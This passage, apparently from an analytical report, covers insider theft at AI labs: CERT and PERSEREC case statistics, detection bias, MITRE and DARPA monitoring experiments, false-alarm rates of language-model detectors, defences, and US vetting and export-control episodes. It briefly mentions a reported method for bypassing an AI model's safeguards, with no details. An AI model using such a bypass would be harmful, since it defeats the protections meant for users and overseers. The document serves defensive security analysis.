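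Carnegie Mellon University's CERT cyber security programme has examined thefts of intellectual property, such as source code and designs, in more detail. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*, by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, builds a preliminary model from 35 cases. In a book chapter published by InformIT, the programme's researchers explain that they found two patterns in such thefts. They had expected one, as with computer sabotage by insiders, where almost every case followed the same very distinct pattern.

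The first pattern is the "entitled independent", an insider who acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or their own business. The Software Engineering Institute (2011), CERT's parent organisation, describes how such a person moves from a sense of entitlement to dissatisfaction, and then to theft and deception. Hollis, the fictional engineer, fits this pattern when she acts alone.

The second is the "ambitious leader", who plans to steal information for some larger purpose and recruits other insiders to gain access the leader lacks. Suppose Hollis wants to found a company that needs the lab's whole training pipeline, but she can access only a third of it. She persuades two friends on other teams to copy the rest in return for shares. The lab now faces three coordinated insiders, although no state has recruited anyone and the company's customers may all be local.

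CERT's cases of intellectual-property theft divided about equally between the two patterns. Leaders are therefore too common for a lab to treat as exceptions, and they weaken the assumption that insiders without a state behind them don't know each other. In the hypothetical lab of 200 employees, the independent model gave at most a 1.7% yearly chance that two insiders would work together. If half of the insiders are leaders, and each leader asks three trusted colleagues who each have a 20% chance of accepting, a leader has a 49% chance of finding at least one accomplice. The yearly chance that the lab has such a pair is then about 4.8%, compared with 5.3% under the state campaign.

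The acceptance rate is invented, but people probably agree more readily to a friend's plan than to a stranger's. A leader also already knows which colleagues are unhappy, while a foreign recruiter would have to find out. Choosing approvers at random hinders both the leader and a foreign handler, but it does not stop three friends from each copying files they can already open without approval.

### When one accomplice suggests another

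Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) gives counts for a much larger collection, roughly 1,100 insiders based on its percentages.

| Recorded feature | Insiders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colluded with at least one other insider | 128 | 11.5% |
| Colluded with at least one outsider | 238 | 21.3% |
| Colluded with both | 67 | 6.0% |
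| Recruited or induced by outsiders | 157 | 14.0% |
| Recruited or induced by competitors | 29 | 2.4% |
| Showed signs of being disgruntled | 51 | 4.6% |

The first three rows overlap. Altogether, 299 insiders colluded with somebody, so almost three-quarters of the collection had no recorded accomplice. This share is higher than the even division between independents and leaders would suggest because that division applies only to theft of intellectual property. CERT also studies other insider crimes, such as sabotage. An administrator can delete a database out of spite without help, but someone who wants to copy a competitor's product may need people from several departments.

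The overlap between inside and outside accomplices is more useful to an investigator than either total. Of the 238 insiders who worked with an outsider, 28% also worked with another insider, compared with about 7% of the rest. An investigator who discovers an outside accomplice therefore has more reason to look for a second employee, since one was about four times as likely to be involved in these cases. The ratio was similar in the invented models, where the chance of a second insider was 41% after a campaign and 10% if employees acted independently.

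The similarity is encouraging, but it does not confirm the models. The CERT figures are counts of people, so a ring of five adds as much to the total as five lone thieves. Investigators who discover an outsider may also search harder for other employees who were involved. And the outsider could be a relative who sells what the insider steals, rather than a state or other organisation.

At least 81 of the 238 insiders who worked with outsiders had not been recruited or induced by them. Many of the 81 may have approached the outsider themselves. An outside accomplice is therefore good evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of recruitment. A lab that finds messages between an employee and a foreign company still needs to find out who wrote first.

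*Spotlight On*, a 2013 CERT report by Collins, Spooner and colleagues, puts thefts involving foreign governments or foreign organisations in a single category. This is sensible for a company trying to keep its designs in the country. But the category combines employees who steal for a private firm abroad with those who take orders from an intelligence officer, so its size is little guide to how many insiders a state directs. A count of state-directed insiders would need to separate the two, and also to record who owned the foreign firm.

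### How common grievances are

Only 51 of CERT's insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, although security frameworks often use the disgruntled employee as their typical insider. Security Magazine's *Refining insider threat profiles* suggests that such employees may be overrepresented in known cases, because they often give warning signs that make their crimes easier to discover, and because a company may find it simpler and less embarrassing to blame an unhappy employee. If so, the true share could be even lower.

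By contrast, the UK study found some disaffection in many insider cases, according to NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*. The difference may be largely one of definition. The British researchers counted employees as disaffected even if they were merely disengaged from their employer and felt no commitment to it, which is true of many people who never steal anything. Researchers classifying a criminal case may record a grievance only if somebody mentioned it at the time.

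Treating employees fairly is worth doing anyway and may prevent some thefts, so neither result justifies ignoring grievances. But a monitoring programme focused mainly on angry people could miss most insiders if CERT's figure is roughly right, and could flag far too many honest employees if it uses the British definition.

### How unequal detection can reverse the shares

All of these collections contain only insiders who were caught, so their proportions are misleading if investigators are more likely to catch one type than another. Suppose 100 insiders steal from a group of companies, 60 of them for a state's recruiter and 40 alone. Investigators catch half of the lone thieves, who copy files in bulk, but only a tenth of the recruits, whose handlers have taught them to be careful. The known cases would then consist of 20 lone thieves and 6 recruits, so recruits would make up 23% of known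 cases but 60% of all insiders who stole.

The same reasoning shows how far each published share could be from the truth. The last column of the table gives the difference in detection needed for a group to make up half of all insiders in the population the researchers studied.

| Group | Share of known cases | How much likelier investigators must be to catch everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Spies recruited by anybody (PERSEREC) | 42% | 1.4 times |
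| Spies recruited by a foreign intelligence service (PERSEREC) | 28% | 2.6 times |
| Malicious insiders recruited or induced by outsiders (CERT) | 14% | 6 times |
| Deliberate infiltrators (the 2013 figure) | 6% | 16 times |

A 1.4-fold or 2.6-fold difference would be unsurprising, so PERSEREC's data can't establish whether most American spies were volunteers. A sixteenfold difference is less plausible, though possible for agents who prepared for years. It is therefore reasonably safe to conclude that placed insiders were a minority in 2013, but much less safe to conclude that recruits were a minority among spies.

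CPNI's *Insider misuse of IT systems* (2013) reports that many people who steal intellectual property do so when they are about to join a rival, whereas people who spy for a state are not usually about to make such a move. A resignation prompts an employer to look at recent downloads, as Google might have done with Linwei Ding. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, gave his employer no such prompt. For years, he copied documents from sensitive databases he had permission to use, took them home and uploaded them to mail servers owned by his Russian handlers.

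A thief without a handler can also offer the material to a buyer who reports him. Daniel Houghton, who worked for Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, downloaded more than 7,000 top-secret files and planned to sell them to the Dutch security services. The Dutch told the British, who arrested him in a sting operation. If a hostile service had approached Houghton first, the Dutch would have had no offer to report.

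But other people can expose a recruit, as Yanjun Xu's arrest exposed Arthur Gau. If that happens often, recruits could be easier to catch than lone thieves, and their true share would be lower than the published share. CPNI's examples suggest that this is less likely when an employee has legitimate access and stays in her job, but nobody has measured detection rates for recruits or lone thieves.

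### Spies who have not been caught yet

Delays in detecting spies can distort trends as well as totals. The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37% to 18%, which Herbig calls a "heartening finding." Better counterintelligence may explain part of the drop, but so may the fact that the data end in 2015. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by then, and people who began in the 1990s and were still spying undetected are not counted. Some of the 36 people PERSEREC added between its 2008 and 2017 reports had begun spying much earlier.

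Delays in catching spies could also hide recruits. Suppose a country has equal numbers of volunteer and recruited spies in every period, and each year investigators have a 30% chance of catching each remaining volunteer and a 5% chance of catching each remaining recruit. After 20 years, they will have caught nearly all the volunteers and 64% of the recruits, so recruits will make up 39% of known cases. After only five years, they will have caught 83% of the volunteers and 23% of the recruits, so recruits will make up 21%. A researcher comparing spies who started 20 years ago with those who started five years ago would see the share of recruits fall by almost half, only because investigators had had less time to catch the recent group.

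In PERSEREC's data, the share of spies recruited by foreign services fell from 39% in the first period to 24% in the last. The invented example shows that delays in detection alone could produce a decline of that size, but not that they did. Such delays do not explain why the share was lowest in the 1980s, since investigators have had more time to find spies from that decade than later ones. The wave of young service members who volunteered to spy is a better explanation for the low share in the 1980s.

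The delay matters for AI labs because their most valuable secrets are only a few years old. If recruits take longer to catch than lone thieves, the first cases at any new kind of company will mostly involve lone thieves. Arrests in the AI industry so far would then be a poor guide to how many recruits investigators will discover over the next ten years.

### Choices made by investigators and prosecutors

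Investigators also choose whom to examine, and their choices can create a pattern that then appears to justify those choices. Suppose an industry has 100,000 engineers, 10,000 of whom have ties to a particular country, and one engineer in a thousand steals in each group. Then 10 thieves have ties to that country and 90 don't. If investigators examine 5,000 people from each group, they find five thieves in each. Half of the known thieves then have ties to that country, although only a tenth of all thieves do.

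Suppose investigators wrongly accuse one in every thousand innocent people they examine, or about five engineers with ties to the country and five without. An innocent engineer with ties is then nine times as likely to be falsely accused as one without, even though the investigators judged every file equally carefully. Advancing Justice | AAJC's concerns about profiling are partly about this kind of error, which reviewing cases one at a time would not reveal.

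A country's large share of known cases could mean that it recruits more people, that its offers tempt more people to steal, or that investigators look harder for connections to it. To check the last explanation, a researcher would need to know how many people of each background investigators examined and how many they cleared. Counts of arrests or convictions don't include either number.

Prosecutors decide which law to charge people under. Herbig reports that since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as agents of a foreign power as in any earlier decade. She suggests this may be because the espionage laws require stronger evidence of a defendant's state of mind. The increase therefore does not show that foreign governments have recruited more agents, since some prosecutors may have preferred a charge they were more likely to prove.

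Researchers have to decide whether to count charges or convictions. A database of economic espionage charges would include Ding, but a database of convictions that survived review would not, because a judge overturned his convictions on those charges. Besides people convicted of espionage, PERSEREC includes people who fled, died or received immunity, if there was clear evidence of spying, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. This avoids excluding spies just because they fled, but it relies on researchers' judgement in some cases that no jury decided.

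A plea bargain can also hide a state's part in a case. Prosecutors often agree to lesser charges to avoid discussing classified information in open court. Orr pleaded guilty to keeping stolen government property, which would look like ordinary theft to someone who read only the name of the offence. No foreign state was involved in his case, but the same charge could hide a state's involvement in another.

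According to PERSEREC's 2002 report, quoted by History News Network, government records include more espionage cases than researchers can describe, because the others are classified. Agencies have the most reason to keep a case secret when it involves a foreign intelligence officer, so published collections probably underrepresent state-directed insiders, though no one outside the agencies knows by how much.

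### What reports of contacts measure

The collections also omit people who refused to be recruited. Employees' reports of suspicious approaches can fill part of this gap and are the closest thing a company has to a record of failed recruitment. But the number of reports depends on how many approaches occur, how many employees recognise them and how many of those employees report them. A company that receives 40 reports after 100 approaches appears to face twice the threat of one that receives 20 after 400, even though it faces a quarter as many approaches and its employees report a larger share of them.

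*Economic Espionage*, a paper from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes how MITRE researchers tested the second and third steps in 2020. They sent LinkedIn messages from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary to 300 randomly chosen employees of a company in the Washington area. The researchers modelled the three messages on real ones and made each more explicit than the last. Some employees reported them, but not all.

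A lab could use such a test to estimate how many employees recruiters approach, which is one of the missing inputs to the campaign model. If 30% of staff report a simulated approach, and the lab receives 12 reports of real ones in a year, recruiters have probably approached about 40 people. The estimate would be rough, because real recruiters pick people who seem unlikely to report them. The lab would also have to check which reports were genuine, since employees will sometimes report harmless recruiters.

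Even a complete count of recruitment approaches would not show how many employees accepted. Those who accept have the strongest reason to stay silent, and someone who reports a clumsy first message may later agree to a better one. A rise in reports after a training course is more likely to reflect better reporting than an increase in approaches.

### From government offices to AI labs

PERSEREC's research concerns national security, and *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), its later study, covers only Department of Defense cases. A stolen plan for a naval operation is useful mainly to a foreign government or an armed group, while a stolen training method is useful to any company with enough computing power, including a local competitor. Commercial motives are therefore likely to be more common among people who steal from a private lab than among those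 who steal from a navy, and CERT's data on intellectual-property theft are probably a better guide to thefts from labs.

CERT's 14% may be too low for AI labs, because states may recruit there more often than at the companies in CERT's collection. Several governments regard frontier AI as strategically important, whereas an ordinary manufacturer's designs may interest a few competitors but no intelligence service. The best available figure may lie between CERT's 14% and the other collection's 42%, but there is no sound way to choose a point in that range, especially as the 42% also includes recruitment by friends and relatives.

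Herbig's sample is also limited to Americans, so it would exclude Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, even if a court convicted him of spying. AI labs employ people from many countries, but her figures cannot show whether foreign employees are more or less likely than Americans to accept recruitment.

Her data on how spies passed on information may apply more directly. Among the forms of material mentioned in public sources, original documents or photographs fell from 51% in the first period to 30% in the last, while electronic files rose from 3% to 28% and information carried in memory rose from 5% to 14%. These figures cover only the forms that became public, and memory is the least likely to leave evidence, so its true share may be higher. Meeting the recipient in person remained the most common way to hand over information, at 57% of the methods recorded since 1990.

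## Experiments and experience with stopping insiders

Collections of past cases include only insiders who were caught. In an experiment, researchers create the insiders themselves, so they know how many a defence misses. The best-known experiments test software that monitors employees' computer activity, which is only one of the defences a lab could use.

### Employees who played thieves

Since 2002, MITRE has studied insiders who misuse legitimate access, and it later tested whether employees would report fake recruiters. Caputo, Maloof and Stephens (2009) explain in *Detecting Insider Theft of Trade Secrets* that work on a prototype detection system led engineers and social scientists to ask how malicious insiders use information differently from honest ones.

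*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment that followed. The researchers recruited 61 MITRE employees and gave each a monitored laptop and ten hours, spread over a week, to research a topic. All the participants were asked to imagine being in financial trouble. Some, chosen at random, also imagined that they were working for an important team and could earn a promotion by doing well. The others imagined that they had accepted a better-paid job with an employer that required inside information about a sensitive contract. Participants thought they were testing software against keystroke logging, and the person running the sessions did not know what the researchers expected to find.

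The pretend thieves ran more searches than the honest participants, downloaded whatever they could find on the topic and tended to keep whole documents. They handed over 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for the others, who spent time selecting and organising their material. The thieves also worked in more separate sessions and showed signs of trying to avoid the monitoring.

Despite this fivefold difference, a lab could not catch thieves just by looking for large downloads, because an engineer who works on training data may move far more than 375 megabytes on an ordinary morning. Participants also did the task on a separate laptop, so the researchers did not have to distinguish the theft from normal work, a limitation that Caputo and colleagues acknowledge. Real thieves may be more careful than the volunteers, who had permission to steal and did not risk their jobs or freedom.

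In 2021, MITRE ran a more realistic experiment with 150 employees on a live corporate network. For the task, everyone searched for internal information, collected it and sent it outside. One group did this as ordinary work for a government customer. Two other groups did it for a competitor, and one of these had deep expertise in cyber attack and defence. Sensors recorded everyone's activity during the week of the task and in the weeks before and after it.

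MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that two common tools "were not helpful" for detecting insider risk: anomaly detection, which looks for departures from normal behaviour, and data-loss prevention, which looks for sensitive files leaving a network. The summary gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how badly the tools performed. The result is plausible, however, because sending a file to a customer can look the same as sending it to a competitor.

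In both experiments, an outsider wanted the information, as a state would. But MITRE's summaries describe only a buyer, not accomplices or a handler who guides the thief.

### Invented thieves in a real company's records

DARPA funded a larger test that did include accomplices. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, used two months of anonymised records from an unnamed company with about 5,500 computer users, each performing about 1,000 recorded actions a day. An independent team led by Carnegie Mellon's CERT programme added invented malicious actions to the records of a few real employees. The team revealed what it had added only after the researchers had produced their results.

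In the main scenario, three insiders conspired by email and instant message to steal intellectual property and found a company. The researchers' software ranked employees, or single days of an employee's activity, by how suspicious they looked. With the best method in October 2012, a randomly chosen malicious day had a 97.9% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen ordinary one, but the worst methods did worse than guessing.

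One method looked for a leader who enlists colleagues. It ranked 9 of September's 98 malicious days among the 50 most suspicious, but only 48 among the top 5,000. It worked well on days when somebody behaved like a leader, but ignored 33 malicious days that did not fit its assumptions. Senator and colleagues considered the whole system "not yet ready for deployment."

*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, extended the test to eight months and 13 kinds of insider scenario. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, later covered 16 months and 28 scenarios. The best method changed from month to month, and nobody could have known in advance which method would be best, so the researchers combined the scores from many methods. The combination came within about 5% of the best single method and generally outperformed methods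 designed for a particular kind of insider. A lab may therefore gain more from several general detectors than from one designed for the insider it expects.

The results for accomplices are encouraging. An analyst working down the list for October 2012 would have reached a member of one trio after 17 entries and a member of another after 13, out of about 150,000, even though the invented actions were only about half a percent of each conspirator's activity. But these ranks come from the method that proved best in hindsight, and an analyst who finds one conspirator still has to find the other two. Goldberg and colleagues expected this to be easy, although the invented conspirators had deliberately communicated very little.

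These trios were stealing for their own company. Other scenarios may have involved outside direction. The combined method scored 0.72 on one called "From Belarus With Love", among the lowest scores that Goldberg and colleagues report. But the title is very weak evidence of what the scenario contained, so the score does not show that insiders with foreign handlers are harder to detect.

### Simulated companies

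Few companies will share records of their employees' behaviour, so most researchers use synthetic ones. *Bridging the Gap* explains how Glasser and Lindauer created the CERT dataset, which simulates 500 days of logins, web browsing, file transfers and email at a large organisation.

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviews 131 studies that used the CERT dataset. It describes five types of insider, each acting alone, including a job-seeker who takes data on a thumb drive and an employee who uploads documents after being laid off. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that software can find two recruits working together.

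The CERT dataset may also be too easy. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) describes ChimeraLog, a newer simulation with 15 attack scenarios, which experts rated as much more realistic than the CERT data. Flynt's *OrgForge-IT* (2026) reports that existing detection methods had an average F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data but 0.83 on ChimeraLog. The F1 score combines the share of insiders found with the share of alarms that are correct.

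### Why most alarms are false

Jurišić and Tomičić mainly criticise researchers for favouring a version of the CERT data with an unrealistic number of insiders, 70 among 1,000 users. A later version has 5 among 4,000. Nearly half the studies used the earlier version, and fewer than a quarter used the later one.

Suppose software detects 80% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees. Among the 1,000 users, it would flag 56 insiders and about 9 honest people, so 86% of its alarms would be correct. Among the 4,000, it would flag 4 insiders and about 40 honest people, so only 9% would be correct, because insiders are much rarer in that group.

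Insiders are rarer still in the invented lab, which has 200 employees and an average of 0.2 insiders a year. If the lab ran the same software once a month and caught 80% of insiders over the year, the software would raise about 150 false alarms for each insider it found. Investigators would have to check every alarm, and might stop taking them seriously.

If a recruiter is involved, finding one insider makes later alarms more likely to be correct. In the campaign model, once one insider had been found, there was a 41% chance that a second was still at work. If investigators could narrow the search to a group of 20 colleagues that would include any second recruit, about 63% of the software's alarms would be correct. That is a reason to examine the colleagues' recent activity, but not to treat them as suspects, since at least 19 of the 20 would be innocent.

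Language models also raise many more false alarms than real ones when insiders are rare. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 found all four malicious entries in a synthetic log but also flagged 39 of the 381 normal ones. In a control run with no malicious entries, it flagged 45 of 385. Four detections are too few to establish how reliable the model was, and newer models may do better.

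Flynt compared ten language models on a simulated company where one employee was careless, another disgruntled and a third malicious. Some models were equally accurate in their final verdicts but differed roughly a hundredfold in how often they raised false alarms when first screening the records. In one part of the test, an attacker misused a colleague's account. The weaker models detected the attack but misclassified the account's owner, who was a victim. A lab looking for accomplices could make the same mistake.

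Researchers have tried to reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence before raising an alert. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that such a rule cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6 on part of the CERT data. Another setup produced fewer than one false alarm every two days, but it detected almost no insiders.

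*When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys, finds that waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm does not always help. A decoy is a fake resource that employees have no reason to use, so opening one is suspicious. If a lab waits until someone has opened three decoys, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more insiders. To detect 99% of insiders again, it has to add decoys or watch for longer, which gives honest employees more chances to open decoys by accident. This can cause more false alarms than the stricter rule prevented.

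### Guards who become accomplices

Guards have protected nuclear material and political leaders for much longer than companies have used detection software. In October 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi was shot and killed by two of her bodyguards. She had sent the army into the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine, that June. Each guard should have protected her from the other, but the army's action had turned both against her.

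Sagan warned that an extra guard at a nuclear site may be working with the attackers, and his warning applies well to this case. Bunn replied that a larger force has enough people for a two-man rule. He is also right if the guards are unlikely to turn for the same reason. A site could improve its chances by pairing guards from different units. Adding a third guard from the same unit, as a three-man rule allows, would help less if a grievance had spread through that unit.

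These sites also need someone to check the guards, who know the routines and may control the alarms. A site that exempts its guards from inspection leaves its most capable potential thieves unwatched. At an AI lab, the nearest equivalents are the administrators who grant access and the security staff who read the logs. US prosecutors allege that the head of IT and security at Safran's Suzhou office warned hackers that the company had discovered their malware. A lab can reduce this risk by having a second team review what administrators do and by storing a copy of the logs where administrators cannot change it.

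The evidence from guarded sites consists of examples and arguments and does not include success rates. It is most useful to labs as a warning against assuming that trusted employees will act independently.

### How the defences compare

The table rates how well seven defences should work against each type of insider and how well they should protect each asset. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence and on how the defences work, not experimental results. The ratings for insider types assume that the defence can cover the asset.

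| Defence | Lone | State-incentivised | State-directed | Placed | Weights | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Two-person approval, with a random approver | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Activity monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
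| Separation of projects | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong if the secret is divisible |
| Reporting of outside approaches | None | Weak | Strong if staff report | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Room searches | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |

### Access, approval and outgoing data

Reducing access works best against employees who steal what they can already reach, as lone and state-incentivised insiders usually do. An intelligence service can adapt by approaching someone who still has access, or by waiting until its agent is given it. Even then, reducing access gains the lab time and leaves it fewer people to protect and brief.

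A lab can restrict access to weights much more tightly than access to insights, because people who apply a training method have to know it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, so restricting access to weights also protects some insights.

Two-person approval is equally useful against all four types if the approver is honest and understands the request. Choosing the approver at random makes it much harder for a handler to have one recruit approve another's request. Approvers can still make honest mistakes, as did the intern who allegedly used Linwei Ding's identification card for him, so the request should list the file, its destination and the reason for moving it. The detection studies did not test any of this. A lab could test it by submitting harmless but improper requests and counting how many its approvers refuse.

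Approval can also protect against sabotage if the lab requires it for changes to training data and code. Limits on outgoing data cannot do this, because a saboteur does not need to take anything out.

Such limits are nevertheless the most dependable protection for weights, since they work regardless of who is behind a theft or how many employees take part. They protect insights much less. At the hypothetical limit of ten kilobytes a second, copying a large model would take years, but copying 50,000 lines of code, or about two megabytes, would take just over three minutes. Even the 375 megabytes that MITRE's pretend thieves collected would take only about ten hours. A lab therefore has to protect its code mainly by controlling who can open it.

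A lab can also make a stolen copy useless. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements in AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. It uses special hardware to protect weights, code and data during processing, so that even the machine's administrators should not be able to read them. A tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Both should work against any type of insider, but neither protects a method that a researcher already understands. The rankings reflect what these experts think is worth developing and don't measure how well existing products work.

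### Monitoring and separation

Activity monitoring has the most experimental evidence of the seven defences, and much of it is discouraging. Monitoring should work best against a lone or state-incentivised insider who suddenly copies many files. The software can't distinguish a lone insider from a state-incentivised one.

A state-directed insider may take only the few documents her handler wants, which leaves less to detect. Anomaly detection compares people with their own past or with their colleagues, and Young and colleagues warn that gradual misconduct can come to look like normal activity. If an insider was placed in the lab and disloyal from her first day, the lab has no honest period to compare her behavior with. Comparing her access with what her current project needs would be more useful.

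Logs are useful even if they don't prevent a theft. Once a lab has another reason to suspect an employee, it can use them to find out what she took and whose accounts she used. For model weights, that may be enough to identify everyone who handled a copy. Logs don't record what an employee tells someone in person.

Dividing projects into compartments limits what a lone insider can steal to her own part of the work. A state-incentivised insider may need more than that to start a company, and would then have to approach colleagues, any of whom could report her. A state can try to recruit in several compartments. An insider it has placed in the lab can also apply for transfers, so the lab should remove her old access whenever she moves.

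Separating knowledge can conflict with other defences, such as job rotation. Rotation helps a lab notice irregularities, but if a method is split across three compartments, an employee who rotates through all three could learn the whole method. Rotating people within a compartment avoids this. To protect model weights, a lab can separate duties as well as knowledge, for example by ensuring that the people who can copy the encrypted file do not control the keys.

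### Reports and room searches

Having staff report suspicious approaches helps most against a recruiter and does little against an insider who acts alone or answers a public offer. When an insider is placed in the lab, no one on staff is approached beforehand, but they may have something to report if she later tries to recruit them. Reports are equally useful against the theft of weights and of insights because they reveal the recruiter, whichever he wants.

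A company normally receives reports only from its own employees. Better sharing of incidents and threat intelligence would let labs pool their reports of a recruiter who approaches only a few people at each lab. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such an improvement second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

A routine check reportedly uncovered the recorder in the Alfozan case, which shows that room searches can work, but not how often they miss something. Searches protect insights more than weights, because people discuss methods aloud. They don't protect against someone who remembers what was said in a meeting she was entitled to attend.

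A lab could test its searches the way the DARPA researchers tested their software. An independent team could hide harmless devices in meeting rooms, without telling the searchers when or where, and count how many the searchers find.

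## Vetting, nationality and government help

A lab will struggle to identify a foreign recruiter by itself, though it can search its rooms and limit its outgoing data. GE Aviation found out about its engineer's paid talk in Nanjing only after the FBI alerted the company. A company can check an applicant's degrees and former employers, but it usually can't know which consultancy is a front or which name an intelligence officer has used recently. Without that information, a lab may rely on something it can see, such as an employee's nationality.

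### An offer of help

In early June 2026, President Donald Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It gave the heads of the defence and energy departments, the intelligence community and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. These partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, running joint exercises and helping with personnel vetting. Help with vetting is therefore optional for both the agencies and the labs.

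The 120 days ran out in early October. By the end of November, no agency or lab seems to have announced a working vetting scheme. One could exist in secret, since an agency would not want recruiters to learn how it works. The memorandum is good evidence that the government thinks it could help with vetting, but not that any lab has received that help.

The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also wanted the government to share classified intelligence with labs and help adapt vetting to sensitive AI work. They ranked partnerships between government and labs sixth in importance. Vetting was a priority but not in their top ten.

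Labs have been hiring people who used to work for the government (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), gives figures from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks job advertisements. Anthropic had advertised 33 jobs related to insider threats so far in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024. OpenAI had advertised 22, up from 9 in 2025. These figures measure how concerned the companies are about insiders but not how many insiders there are.

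Former officials know how recruiters work, but their knowledge of particular operations becomes outdated after they leave the government. OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with a US security clearance, which would make it easier for an agency to brief the investigator on current threats. The agency would still have to decide that warning the lab was worth the risk of exposing its source.

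Government help would also have drawbacks for a lab. The agencies that would vet its staff may also be its customers, and NSPM-11 directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A lab in a dispute with the Pentagon might hesitate to give it hundreds of personnel files. Government vetting also does not reliably stop spies, as shown by John Walker, who betrayed US Navy secrets for well over a decade.

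### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use the company's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers.

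Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials sent the letter because they were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The letter was not a response to an insider threat. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the partner that found the method. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said that other public models could find the same software flaws.

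On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff. His letter did not exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The reported terms do not mention vetting employees.

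For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees needed a licence to use Mythos, and for eighteen days they needed one to use Fable. The episode showed that a government can cut off a lab's foreign staff from its models overnight, but gave almost no evidence about whether this prevents theft. Nobody has reported that the restriction stopped a recruited insider, or measured how much work it delayed. The foreign staff also kept what they already knew about how the models worked.

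The ban's legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown writes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The department could send a similar letter about another model. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

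### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The June letter stretched a rule that other industries have followed for decades. Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco could export a controlled design to India by showing it to an Indian colleague on her screen.

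Chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities manage this risk with a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects the plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. If the plan works, most employees can do their jobs normally, and the company needs licences for only a few roles.

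Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt these plans and also log what their staff ask internal models and what the models answer. Other companies can log who opened which file, but an AI model may produce controlled information that was never in a file. For example, a researcher testing whether an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon might receive an answer that the law restricts.

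A control plan would also help against insiders, since it requires a lab to list its sensitive assets and record who uses them. But the deemed-export rule concerns only foreign recipients. A lab that screened only them would have missed Glenn Duffie Shriver, the American graduate whom Chinese intelligence paid to seek government work, and all 209 people in PERSEREC's study of espionage, who were American citizens.

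The rules treat foreign employees differently depending on their nationality. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person, and officials examine that person's résumé for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until they decide. For technology covered by the separate rules on weapons exports, the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. Even a lab that wanted to judge every employee individually would have to exclude some of them from certain weapons-related tests because of their nationality.

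### Screening contacts and access

The weapons rules also say that nationality alone does not bar a person from access. In some cases, an organisation can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of by nationality. These contacts include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.

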